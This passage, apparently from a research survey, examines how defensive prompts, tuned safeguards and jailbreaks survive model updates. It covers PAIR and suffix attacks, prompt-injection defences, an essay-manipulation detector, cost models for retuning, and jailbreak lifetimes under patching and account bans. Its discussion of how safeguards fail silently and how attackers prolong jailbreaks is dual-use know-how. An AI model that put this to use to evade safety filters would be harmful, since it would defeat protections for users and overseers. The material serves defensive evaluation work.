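A 2% failure rate can still be a serious problem in a product with so many steps. Suppose each of the 33 calls failed independently 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of them fails would be

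$$1 - 0.98^{33} \approx 49\%$$

This is a worst case because some tests may cover a whole question instead of a single call, and not every failed call ruins the answer.

Many of the failures involved requirements the prompts had not stated. When someone asked how a figure had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 often did not sort the results by date, which GPT-4-32k had done without being told. It also shortened column names so they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks the software could not read. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned developers to expect this kind of trouble, because the model follows instructions more literally and infers less about what the user meant.

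Tripathi and colleagues responded by rewriting the prompts to spell out what the old model had inferred. The original prompt for one step was a few lines long. The new version specifies the output format, tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies, and states what to return when there is nothing to extract. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests, although the first migration took a couple of months. This result somewhat overstates how well the prompts work, since the developers could see which tests were failing while they rewrote them.

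### Task knowledge and model habits

An instruction may improve a model's score by supplying a fact or rule that the task requires, such as that column names contain underscores. It may also correct a tendency of one particular model, such as failing to use the list of participants unless it comes first. Information about the task remains true when the model changes and helps any model that lacks it, whereas a correction helps only models with the same tendency and can interfere with the performance of others.

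Automatic search selects prompts only by score, so it cannot distinguish a fix for one model's habits from better advice about the task. If fixing a formatting habit gains four points and better chess advice gains two, the search will favour the formatting fix. This may be why the prompts with the largest gains on their own model can transfer poorly to others. This explanation also fits the soft-prompt results, where longer training barely improved the source model's score and made the prompt less useful on other models.

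The Tursio prompts that failed on the newer model contained correct facts about the task, but they were incomplete, and GPT-4-32k had filled in the gaps in a way the developers liked. The developers were relying on that model's default behavior, even though nothing in the prompts looked specific to it. A short prompt that works perfectly on one model may therefore be riskier to move than a long one that spells everything out.

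Task knowledge does not always transfer, either. The written descriptions of objects were almost pure task knowledge, yet they did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps the newer model could already recognize the objects, or the descriptions emphasised features that only the older model had trouble detecting. In the first case, the retained effect would be low even though nothing was wrong with the prompt. Newer models will often need less guidance, so a shrinking benefit is sometimes a reason to delete a prompt instead of retuning it.

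Takada's separation of instructions from layout suggests a simple precaution, which could also be useful for readable prompts that serve as safeguards. A team can store the task rules, examples and formatting separately, and test the new model with each part removed in turn. The team can then keep the parts that still help and repeat the search only for the others.

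## What it costs to keep a safety artifact working

A team that relies on a tuned safeguard has to check it after every model update and sometimes tune it again. How often the team must retune depends on how well such safeguards carry over from one model to the next, and published results vary widely, even for a single safeguard.

### Protection on models outside the tuning

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues tuned their defensive string on Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged with several other models. The table shows how often the PAIR attack succeeded without and with the string. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are two public sets of harmful requests.

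| Model | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% |

The string lowered the same attack's success rate on GPT-4 by 44 percentage points on one benchmark but by less than 3 on HarmBench. HarmBench includes kinds of request, such as copyright infringement, that the tuning examples did not cover, and the two benchmarks use different judges. Llama-2-7B rarely complied even without the string, so retained effect is not a useful measure for that model.

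Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, alternated between tuning a 15-token defensive prefix and tuning an attack string, so that the prefix was trained against new attacks. They also included ordinary questions in the loss so that the model would still answer them. Suffix attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 92% of the time with no prefix, 1% with a prefix tuned on Vicuna itself, and 2% with one tuned on Llama-3-8B. Almost no attack in the earlier sections transferred between model families that well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a defensive string only strengthens a tendency to refuse that safety training has already created.

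Mo's team also tuned one prefix jointly on two Vicuna models and used it on OpenAI's models. It lowered the PAIR attack's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. A plain written reminder to put safety first did nearly as well, at 9% and 4%. The tuned prefix's main advantage over the reminder was that it did less damage to ordinary answers. GPT-3.5's score on MT-bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.39 to 8.06 with the prefix and to 5.57 with the reminder.

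A newer safeguard was much less reliable on other models. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tuned a readable prompt that makes a model check student essays for hidden instructions to an AI grader. They tested it on 143 manipulated essays from a real university course and 100 honest ones. The table shows the share of manipulated essays that each model caught.

| Model | Starting prompt | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini | Prompt tuned on the model itself |
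|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 8% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% | 89% |

A safety team needs to know the miss rate as well as the retained effect. The retained effect is 18% on GPT-4.1-nano, and 47% and 46% on the two Gemini models. Although the two Gemini models are nearly equal on this measure, Flash misses 2% of the attacks and Flash-Lite misses 61%, because Flash was already good at the task.

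Retuning the prompt made it work on Flash-Lite, but it then flagged 19% of the honest essays, while the transferred prompt had flagged none. Retuning helped GPT-4.1-nano much less, and that model still missed two thirds of the attacks. It may be too weak for the task.

Staying with one provider doesn't seem to help much either. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a safeguard that places a single example of a refused attack before every request. For each of 23 models, they picked the best of 220 examples, then tried those choices on other models. An example picked on a model from the same provider lowered attack success by 28.6 points, no better than one picked on a random model. One picked on the model that gave the most similar answers to a shared set of prompts lowered it by 32.7 points. This 4.1-point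 advantage shrank to 0.9 when a language model, rather than a list of refusal phrases, was used to judge whether attacks had succeeded.

None of these experiments follows a safeguard from one release of a model to its direct successor. Mo and colleagues come closest, reporting that prefixes transferred better between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B than between other pairs. However, they compared final success rates, and Llama 2 was much harder to jailbreak than Vicuna to begin with. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five protective vectors, a soft prompt, for Llama 3 and another five for its successor, Llama 3.1, but did not try either set on the other model. Both models accept vectors of the same length, so trying the swap would take an afternoon.

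### A yearly bill

Suppose a team keeps one tuned safeguard on each of $N$ models, and each model changes $u$ times a year. After each change the team tests the old safeguard, at cost $T$. If it no longer meets the team's standard, the team retunes and revalidates it, at cost $R$. With $s$ as the share of safeguards that survive a change,

$$\text{yearly cost} = N\,u\,\big(T + (1-s)\,R\big)$$

The following values are invented. With four models, three changes a year, $T = 10$ GPU-hours and $R = 12$ GPU-hours, the bill is

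$$4 \times 3 \times (10 + 0.8 \times 12) \approx 235 \quad (s=0.2), \qquad 4 \times 3 \times (10 + 0.2 \times 12) \approx 149 \quad (s=0.8)$$

Testing takes 120 GPU-hours a year in both cases, half of the larger total and four fifths of the smaller one. Even a safeguard that survived every update would need this testing.

The same numbers have an awkward consequence. A team that skipped the test and retuned after every change would pay $4 \times 3 \times 12 = 144$ GPU-hours, less than either figure above. Since $R$ already includes a full validation, a team that tests, fails and retunes pays for testing twice. Testing first is cheaper only if

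$$T + (1-s)R < R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T < sR$$

With the invented values, more than 83% of safeguards would have to survive.

Published figures suggest that real values of $T$ and $R$ differ a lot by method. Chen and colleagues needed four A100 graphics processors for one hour per model, or 4 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues report a few hours for their string, about an eighth of what tuning an attack suffix takes. For steering images, Phute and Balakrishnan needed around 2,000 steps for one model and 5,000 to 10,000 for a joint image, and the joint sycophancy image was still improving after 20,000. Each joint step also takes a lot of compute because it averages gradients over 20 altered copies of the image. For all these methods, a thorough test could easily take as much compute as the tuning.

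Helm's method, by contrast, took 21,780 model calls to choose an example for one model (220 candidates, each tried on 99 attacks) but only 550 to test the finished choice. The whole study made about 1.5 million calls for roughly $1,000, so at that average price the search costs about $15 per model and the test about 40 cents. Because the test is about 40 times cheaper, testing first saves money on average if more than one safeguard in 40 survives.

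### How often models change

The best evidence on $u$ comes from Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosting platforms have withdrawn the models Verint uses roughly every 12 months. Each withdrawal affects every product built on that model, and Verint has more than a dozen such products. With $u = 1$, the total in the invented example falls to 78 GPU-hours at $s = 0.2$ and 50 at $s = 0.8$.

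Three changes a year is still plausible for a team that also fine-tunes or quantizes its models between replacements. Edits to the system prompt may also count as changes. When Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, the success rate of attacks on it without any defence ranged from 22% to 80%.

Casey's team had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service's prompt is a mild safeguard against invented answers because it instructs the model to answer only from supplied documents and to admit when it can't. With the same prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave more correct answers, by an estimated 12.8 percentage points on the company's questions and 8.2 on public ones. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 11.7% to 4.3% on the company's questions but rose from 5.5% to 8.0% on the public ones.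 The team did not run the models without the prompt, so the newer model may account for the entire gain.

The company chose two other models because its cheapest good candidate could not process files. A migration can therefore also increase $N$.

### Retune, replace or do without

Retuning after a failed test may not improve anything. Casey and colleagues tried five adapted prompts on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, two written by hand and three produced by automatic tools. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both the company's questions and the public ones. One automatic prompt gained 8 points on the company's questions, partly because the model declined to answer more often, and gained nothing on the public ones.

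Translating an artifact for the new model avoids a new search. This can work for steering vectors, but recycled soft prompts gave only 5% to 17% of the benefit of new ones on T5 Base. Chen's protective vectors would probably translate even worse, because the absolute values of their entries add up to more than 100 times the total for real word embeddings.

Joint optimization raises $s$, but it also raises $R$. It saves money if

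$$(1-s_{\text{joint}})\,R_{\text{joint}} < (1-s_{\text{single}})\,R_{\text{single}}$$

If tuning takes 2 of the 12 GPU-hours in $R$ and validation takes the other 10 (again invented figures), joint tuning that takes five times as long raises $R$ to 20. If it also raises $s$ from 0.2 to 0.6, yearly compute falls only from 235 to 216 GPU-hours. The rise in $s$ is also uncertain. Joint tuning roughly tripled the retained effect of SRAF's fingerprint strings on Vicuna, but jointly tuned steering images still had little effect on unfamiliar models.

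A small library of safeguards may be a better use of effort. Helm and colleagues found that examples tuned on three well-chosen models gave 93% to 99% of the protection available from all 23, when each target used the examples from whichever of the three it behaved most like.

Keeping the old model preserves the safeguard completely, but the user goes without the new model's improvements, including any better resistance to attacks. Customers of a commercial provider can keep the old model only until the provider shuts it down. This option makes most sense for open models used in narrow, stable jobs.

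Plain instructions take almost no effort to write, so $R$ is close to zero. They still need testing, because the same sentence affects different models differently. Chen and colleagues added a reminder not to follow instructions found in outside data. It cut the success rate of simple injected commands from 69% to 30% on Llama 3.1, but on Qwen2.5 the rate went from 93% to 95%. In a test with software tools, the reminder made all four models slightly or much easier to hijack. Repeating the user's task after the data worked better in that test, lowering the attack success rate on every model, from a range of 20–33% to 3–21%.

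A separate filter, a second model that screens inputs, stays the same when the main model changes. In Liu's essay test, a filter based on Llama 3.1 caught 61% of the manipulated essays and wrongly flagged 19% of the honest ones. The tuned prompt did better on GPT-4.1-mini, catching 84% and wrongly flagging 11%. But on GPT-4.1-nano, a prompt tuned for another model caught only 15%. For a team that changes models often, a filter is probably the safer main defense, with a tuned prompt as an addition. The filter adds computation to every request, and its operator still has to update it as attacks change.

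### When nothing appears to break

Some failures are easy to notice. Casey's team immediately dropped two of the models it was considering because they could not reliably produce the output format that the product's software reads. A safeguard usually fails silently, with no such error. The image or prompt is still attached to every request, the model still answers normally, and the attacks the safeguard should stop may be too rare for anyone to notice that they now succeed.

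On GPT-4.1-nano, for example, Liu's prompt missed 85% of the manipulated essays but passed all the honest ones, whereas on the source model it had wrongly flagged 11% of them. A teacher who switched to the cheaper model would have seen the false alarms stop and might well have taken that for an improvement.

A regression test (a fixed set of checks that a team repeats after every change) can catch this if it runs both attacks and ordinary requests on the new model, each with and without the artifact. Running the attacks with the artifact attached shows whether the system is safe enough, and repeating them without it shows whether the artifact is responsible.

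Tests of a safeguard need to include ordinary requests, because a safeguard that blocks everything would pass any test made only of attacks. In Helm's study, the selected examples lowered the models' compliance with harmless requests from 73% to 41%. On attacks not used in the selection, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones, so the safeguard had mostly made the models refuse more requests of every kind.

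The attacks in the test also go out of date, because they were tuned on the old model. If they fail with and without the artifact, the test no longer measures protection and needs new attacks.

Ideally, the team tunes the attacks against the new model with the safeguard in place. When Mo and colleagues did this on Vicuna, suffix attacks succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 1% without this tuning. Chen's vectors stopped nearly all prewritten injections in the largest test, but suffixes tuned against the protected models still worked 49% of the time on average.

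The necessary number of attacks depends on how small a loss the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attacks. Noticing a fall from 84% to 74% takes about 260, and a fall from 84% to 79% takes about 940. Using the same attacks on both models reduces these numbers somewhat.

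A collapse is much easier to detect. If a team runs ten attacks and raises an alarm when the safeguard catches fewer than five, it can tell an 84% detection rate from a 15% one with at most a 1% chance of error either way. Ten attacks are cheap enough to run every day, which helps when a provider changes a model without notice. The team can start retuning as soon as the alarm is raised and save the expensive test for whichever version it means to deploy.

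Helm and colleagues describe another use for ten prompts. By comparing a new model's answers with stored answers from models they had already tested, they could identify the most easily jailbroken quarter of models fairly well. This predicts how vulnerable a model is without defenses, which helps a team decide where to test first, but it doesn't show whether an old safeguard still works.

Errors by the judge can hide a decline too. Casey's team had three people grade 146 answers together, then compared several automatic judges with their verdicts. On the company's own questions, the best judge accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If $p$ is the true share of correct answers, the judge reports

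$$q = 0.905\,p + 0.375\,(1-p) = 0.375 + 0.53\,p$$

A real fall of 10 points would therefore look like a fall of 5.3. Casey and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that also allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They can reuse the human grades at the next migration. A judge that scores attack success needs the same calibration, preferably on answers from the new model.

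### Photos that nobody can retune

To protect themselves from face recognition, some people alter their photos before posting them. Fawkes, a tool that Shan, Wenger and colleagues released in 2020, changes the pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. If a company trains a face recognition system on someone's altered photos, the system should learn a misleading representation of that person and fail to recognise them in unaltered photos.

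This control artifact has an unusually hard task because its makers tune it on the recognition models available at the time, but it has to work on models that other people choose later. The person in the photo can't test it on those later models or replace the copies that others have already collected, so in the cost model, no amount of spending on $R$ will help.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this asymmetry defeats the whole approach. A company can keep the photos and wait for a better recognition model, even if it knows nothing about Fawkes. If it knows about the tool, which is public, it can run it on its own pictures and train a model to ignore the changes. They demonstrated both strategies against Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, and showed that a company can also learn to detect altered photos.

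After Microsoft changed its Azure face-recognition service in early 2021, the Fawkes team found that their tool had become less effective and released a stronger version. The new version helped protect new photos but could not protect those already collected.

The protection also has to hold against every later model, because a single model that defeats it is enough to identify someone. If each new generation of models independently had an 80% chance of leaving it intact (an invented and probably generous figure), it would have a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of surviving five generations.

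Newer evidence from a related use supports the same conclusion. Artists apply tools such as Glaze to their pictures to stop image generators from learning their style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple, widely available processing, such as enlarging the picture with upscaling software, got around the protections they tested. An altered photo may still thwart a careless collector using an old model, but someone who needs to stay unrecognised for years would do better not to post one at all.

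## How long an attack stays useful

Model changes break attacks as well as safeguards, but "attack" can mean three things with very different lifetimes. A single input, such as one suffix or one handwritten prompt, may stop working within a day. The method that produced it can often make a replacement for the new model. The weakness that the method exploits may last for years. For example, a model trained to follow instructions will also follow some it should refuse. When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, it usually means that it has blocked the single input.

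### Old inputs on new versions

Few studies have followed attacks through a long series of releases. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from June 2023 to November 2024, along with several generations of Llama and Qwen. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the essay test.)

Of the two kinds of attack they used, only the altered classification questions show how long an input keeps working, because these questions stayed the same for every version. Many came from AdvGLUE, a 2021 collection of texts that researchers had reworded to fool much smaller language models. The jailbreak methods GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to each target, so each version received new prompts fitted to it.

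The table uses results from the supplementary tables of *Robustness Over Time*. The last column gives the share of normal accuracy that each version lost on the altered film reviews.

| Version | Plain harmful requests refused | GPTFuzz prompts refused | Accuracy lost on altered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56.2% | 45.0% |
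| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 31.8% |

In the GPTFuzz column, GPT-4o resisted the attack better with each release, but GPT-4's April 2024 release lost all the resistance that earlier releases had gained. Even the newest version failed to refuse 45% of the prompts, more than a year after the GPTFuzz paper appeared.

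The altered reviews seem to have stayed effective, since every version of GPT-4o lost about 30% of its accuracy on them. But the normal and altered reviews come from different collections, and the altered ones may be harder. The study's test of whether one sentence follows from another also gives reason for caution. When the prompt included worked examples, all seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost exactly 19.7% of their accuracy on the altered questions. The alterations themselves are unlikely to have caused such a uniform loss. Most likely the models gave the same answer to every question, and that answer was right less often in the altered collection.

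A version can also resist jailbreaks better and do worse on classification. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused the most jailbreaks of the three, but it labelled only 18.9% of normal film reviews correctly, compared with 87.4% for its predecessor. When the instructions were altered, its accuracy fell to 3.8%, against 55.6% for the predecessor. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so misjudged reviews can't be the only cause. Liu and colleagues found that this version often failed to use the required answer format. Its accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than its predecessor's (15.1 against 31.8) only because it was already so low.

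They suspected that safety training had caused the decline. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The tuned model refused more jailbreaks but did worse on three of the five classification tests.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because base models, which have had no training to refuse, were scored as refusing 96% to 100% of plain harmful requests. The judge probably counted useless continuations as refusals.

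From the fourth week of 2024, the researchers also sent the classification questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week. GPT-4's results barely changed. GPT-3.5's results changed sharply between 12 and 19 February and only slightly afterwards. OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February. In this test, the effect of a fixed input changed with the model version rather than wearing off gradually. The weekly checks did not include jailbreaks, which a provider has more reason to block between releases.

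Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found a clearer decline for jailbreaks. They applied 11 published methods to 60 harmful questions to make 660 attacks, and tested the methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The methods succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question, and by that standard some methods did far worse than their inventors had reported. Several of these methods reword the question until the model agrees to answer, and the reworded question may differ in meaning from the original. Stricter scoring can therefore explain part of an old attack's apparent decline.

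0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, catalogues them and tries them on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 catalogued jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. If all 91 were among the 130, then 70% survived the first upgrade. The count of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say whether it grew between tests, and 0DIN sells a scanner based on the catalogue, so these numbers are best read as a rough trend.

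### Popular prompts in 2023

Handwritten jailbreaks also gain and lose popularity over time. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied 76 of them from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted prompts and voted on them. They used 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 to estimate each prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on each day.

They used these votes to simulate which jailbreaks people might have used. They assumed that half the choices came from novices, who pick a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, and half from experienced users, who follow whichever prompts are gaining votes fastest. In the simulation, the dominant prompts changed several times within ten months.

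Popularity doesn't reliably show whether a prompt still works, though. A prompt can keep a high vote total long after it has stopped working, or lose attention while it still works because people have moved on to newer prompts. The data are also a poor measure of how fast prompts became popular, because Piet and colleagues treated the day a prompt had the most net votes as its first appearance and discarded everything earlier.

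Piet and colleagues also trained a jailbreak detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to only 5.5% over nine months. New prompts were evidently similar to old ones, which suggests that individual prompts changed much faster than the tricks they relied on. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own labels, the average miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests.

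Other attacks may not drift this slowly. The data set covers prompts that people wrote by hand, and the researchers warn that self-training could fail against entirely new attacks, such as optimized suffixes.

### Filters and daily patching

An attack can stop working even if the model's weights haven't changed, because many providers also filter requests and answers. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can update a small filter much more often.

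Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out how fast such a response could be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below some limit. In their example, a hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks that its filters catch, that people post online or that researchers report for a reward. It adds them to the training data and updates both the assistant and the filters every 24 hours. (The filter update alone could block a known input.)

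The 24 hours start only when the developer learns of the jailbreak, so it stays useful for as long as it goes unnoticed, plus the time needed to fix it. If the developer has a 20% chance of noticing it each day, discovery takes five days on average and the jailbreak lasts about six. At 1% a day, it lasts about 101 days. With daily patching, most of a jailbreak's life is the time before discovery, and someone can extend that time by using it rarely.

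The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks to keep companies from closing them. Outsiders, including researchers who want to help, often have no good way to report a jailbreak to a developer, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

Clymer and colleagues also allow for attacks that a daily patch doesn't stop. In that case, their developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example values, the estimated risk took three months to exceed the limit. It took that long because the harm they model takes a novice weeks or months of work. They concede that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

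### Fixed inputs and surviving weaknesses

Public accounts from 2026 mostly describe how long a jailbreak took to find, and give less detail on how long it kept working. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes one of the better-documented cases, in which reports of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached US officials within days of the model's release in June. The government then restricted access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. It was still unavailable on 26 June. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that the model later returned with an updated filter, which Anthropic says blocks the specific exploit more than 99% of the time.

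The public could therefore have used this jailbreak for only a few days, mainly because the model itself was unavailable the rest of the time. The underlying weakness may be much harder to remove. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts were ordinary requests to find and fix software flaws, and that a model unable to answer them would also be worse at defending software.

Attack methods also outlast individual inputs. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. When the institute tested GPT-5.6 before launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute had reported, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent.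 Those inputs were therefore obsolete before the public could use the model, but the testers could still find new ones.

Finding a replacement attack is becoming harder for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributes such gains in resistance to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were barely more resistant.

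How long an attack stays useful depends heavily on the model's provider. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tried a set of attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of breaking each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. A known attack may therefore fail against one company's model and still work on a competitor's for months.

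### Downloaded copies

A provider can patch or retire a model that it runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An input that works on a downloaded copy will keep working for as long as someone runs the same weights with the same settings, even if the developer releases a safer version. It will probably also work on quantized copies, and often on fine-tuned ones.

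Open models are also easier to attack. Davies estimates that breaking them takes about one fifteenth of the effort needed for closed models. An attacker can practise on a private copy, without filters, logs or the risk of losing an account, and then use the finished input against a business that runs the same model.

Old jailbreaks are a problem for a company whose public chatbot runs on an old open model. The company can add filters or switch models, but it has to do this itself, and it may not know that a working attack is circulating. Someone who runs a private copy only to get harmful answers doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune away the model's refusals.

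### One success in twenty tries

A weakened attack can remain useful when a weakened safeguard would not. If an input works with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

for an input that works 5% of the time and an attacker who tries 20 times. Suppose a model update cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. The average number of tries before it works rises from 2 to 20, which is a minor nuisance for someone with an automated script. A safeguard that works 5% of the time lets through 19 attacks out of 20 and is worthless. Even one that stops 95% of attacks has only a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row.

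This arithmetic overstates the attacker's chances, because tries are rarely independent. Suppose an input works half the time on one request in ten and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but an attacker who makes 20 tries at a randomly chosen request has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. Successes do cluster somewhat in practice. Zou's suffixes, for example, tended to work on the same requests to GPT-4. An attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds can avoid this problem by switching requests.

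Failed tries also leave traces. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer logs blocked requests, suspends accounts that keep making suspicious ones, and then bans them. In serious cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. If each failed try carries a probability $b$ of a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}$$

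With $p = 5\%$ and $b = 10\%$ (an invented value), an attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas one who never faces a ban succeeds eventually. With three accounts, the chance rises to 72%, so bans help much more when the provider checks identities and makes new accounts hard to get.

The number of successes an attacker needs matters just as much. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice who needs many answers over several weeks and can use at most about three a day. If the project takes 60 answers, it lasts at least 20 days. Without patching, one jailbreak that took seven hours to find could supply all 60. If the developer closes each jailbreak within a day, the novice has to find a new one every day, which comes to 140 hours of searching at seven hours each. That estimate is probably too high, because a variant of yesterday's jailbreak should take less time to find.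 But a patch the next day doesn't stop an attacker who only needs to trick an agent into sending one email.
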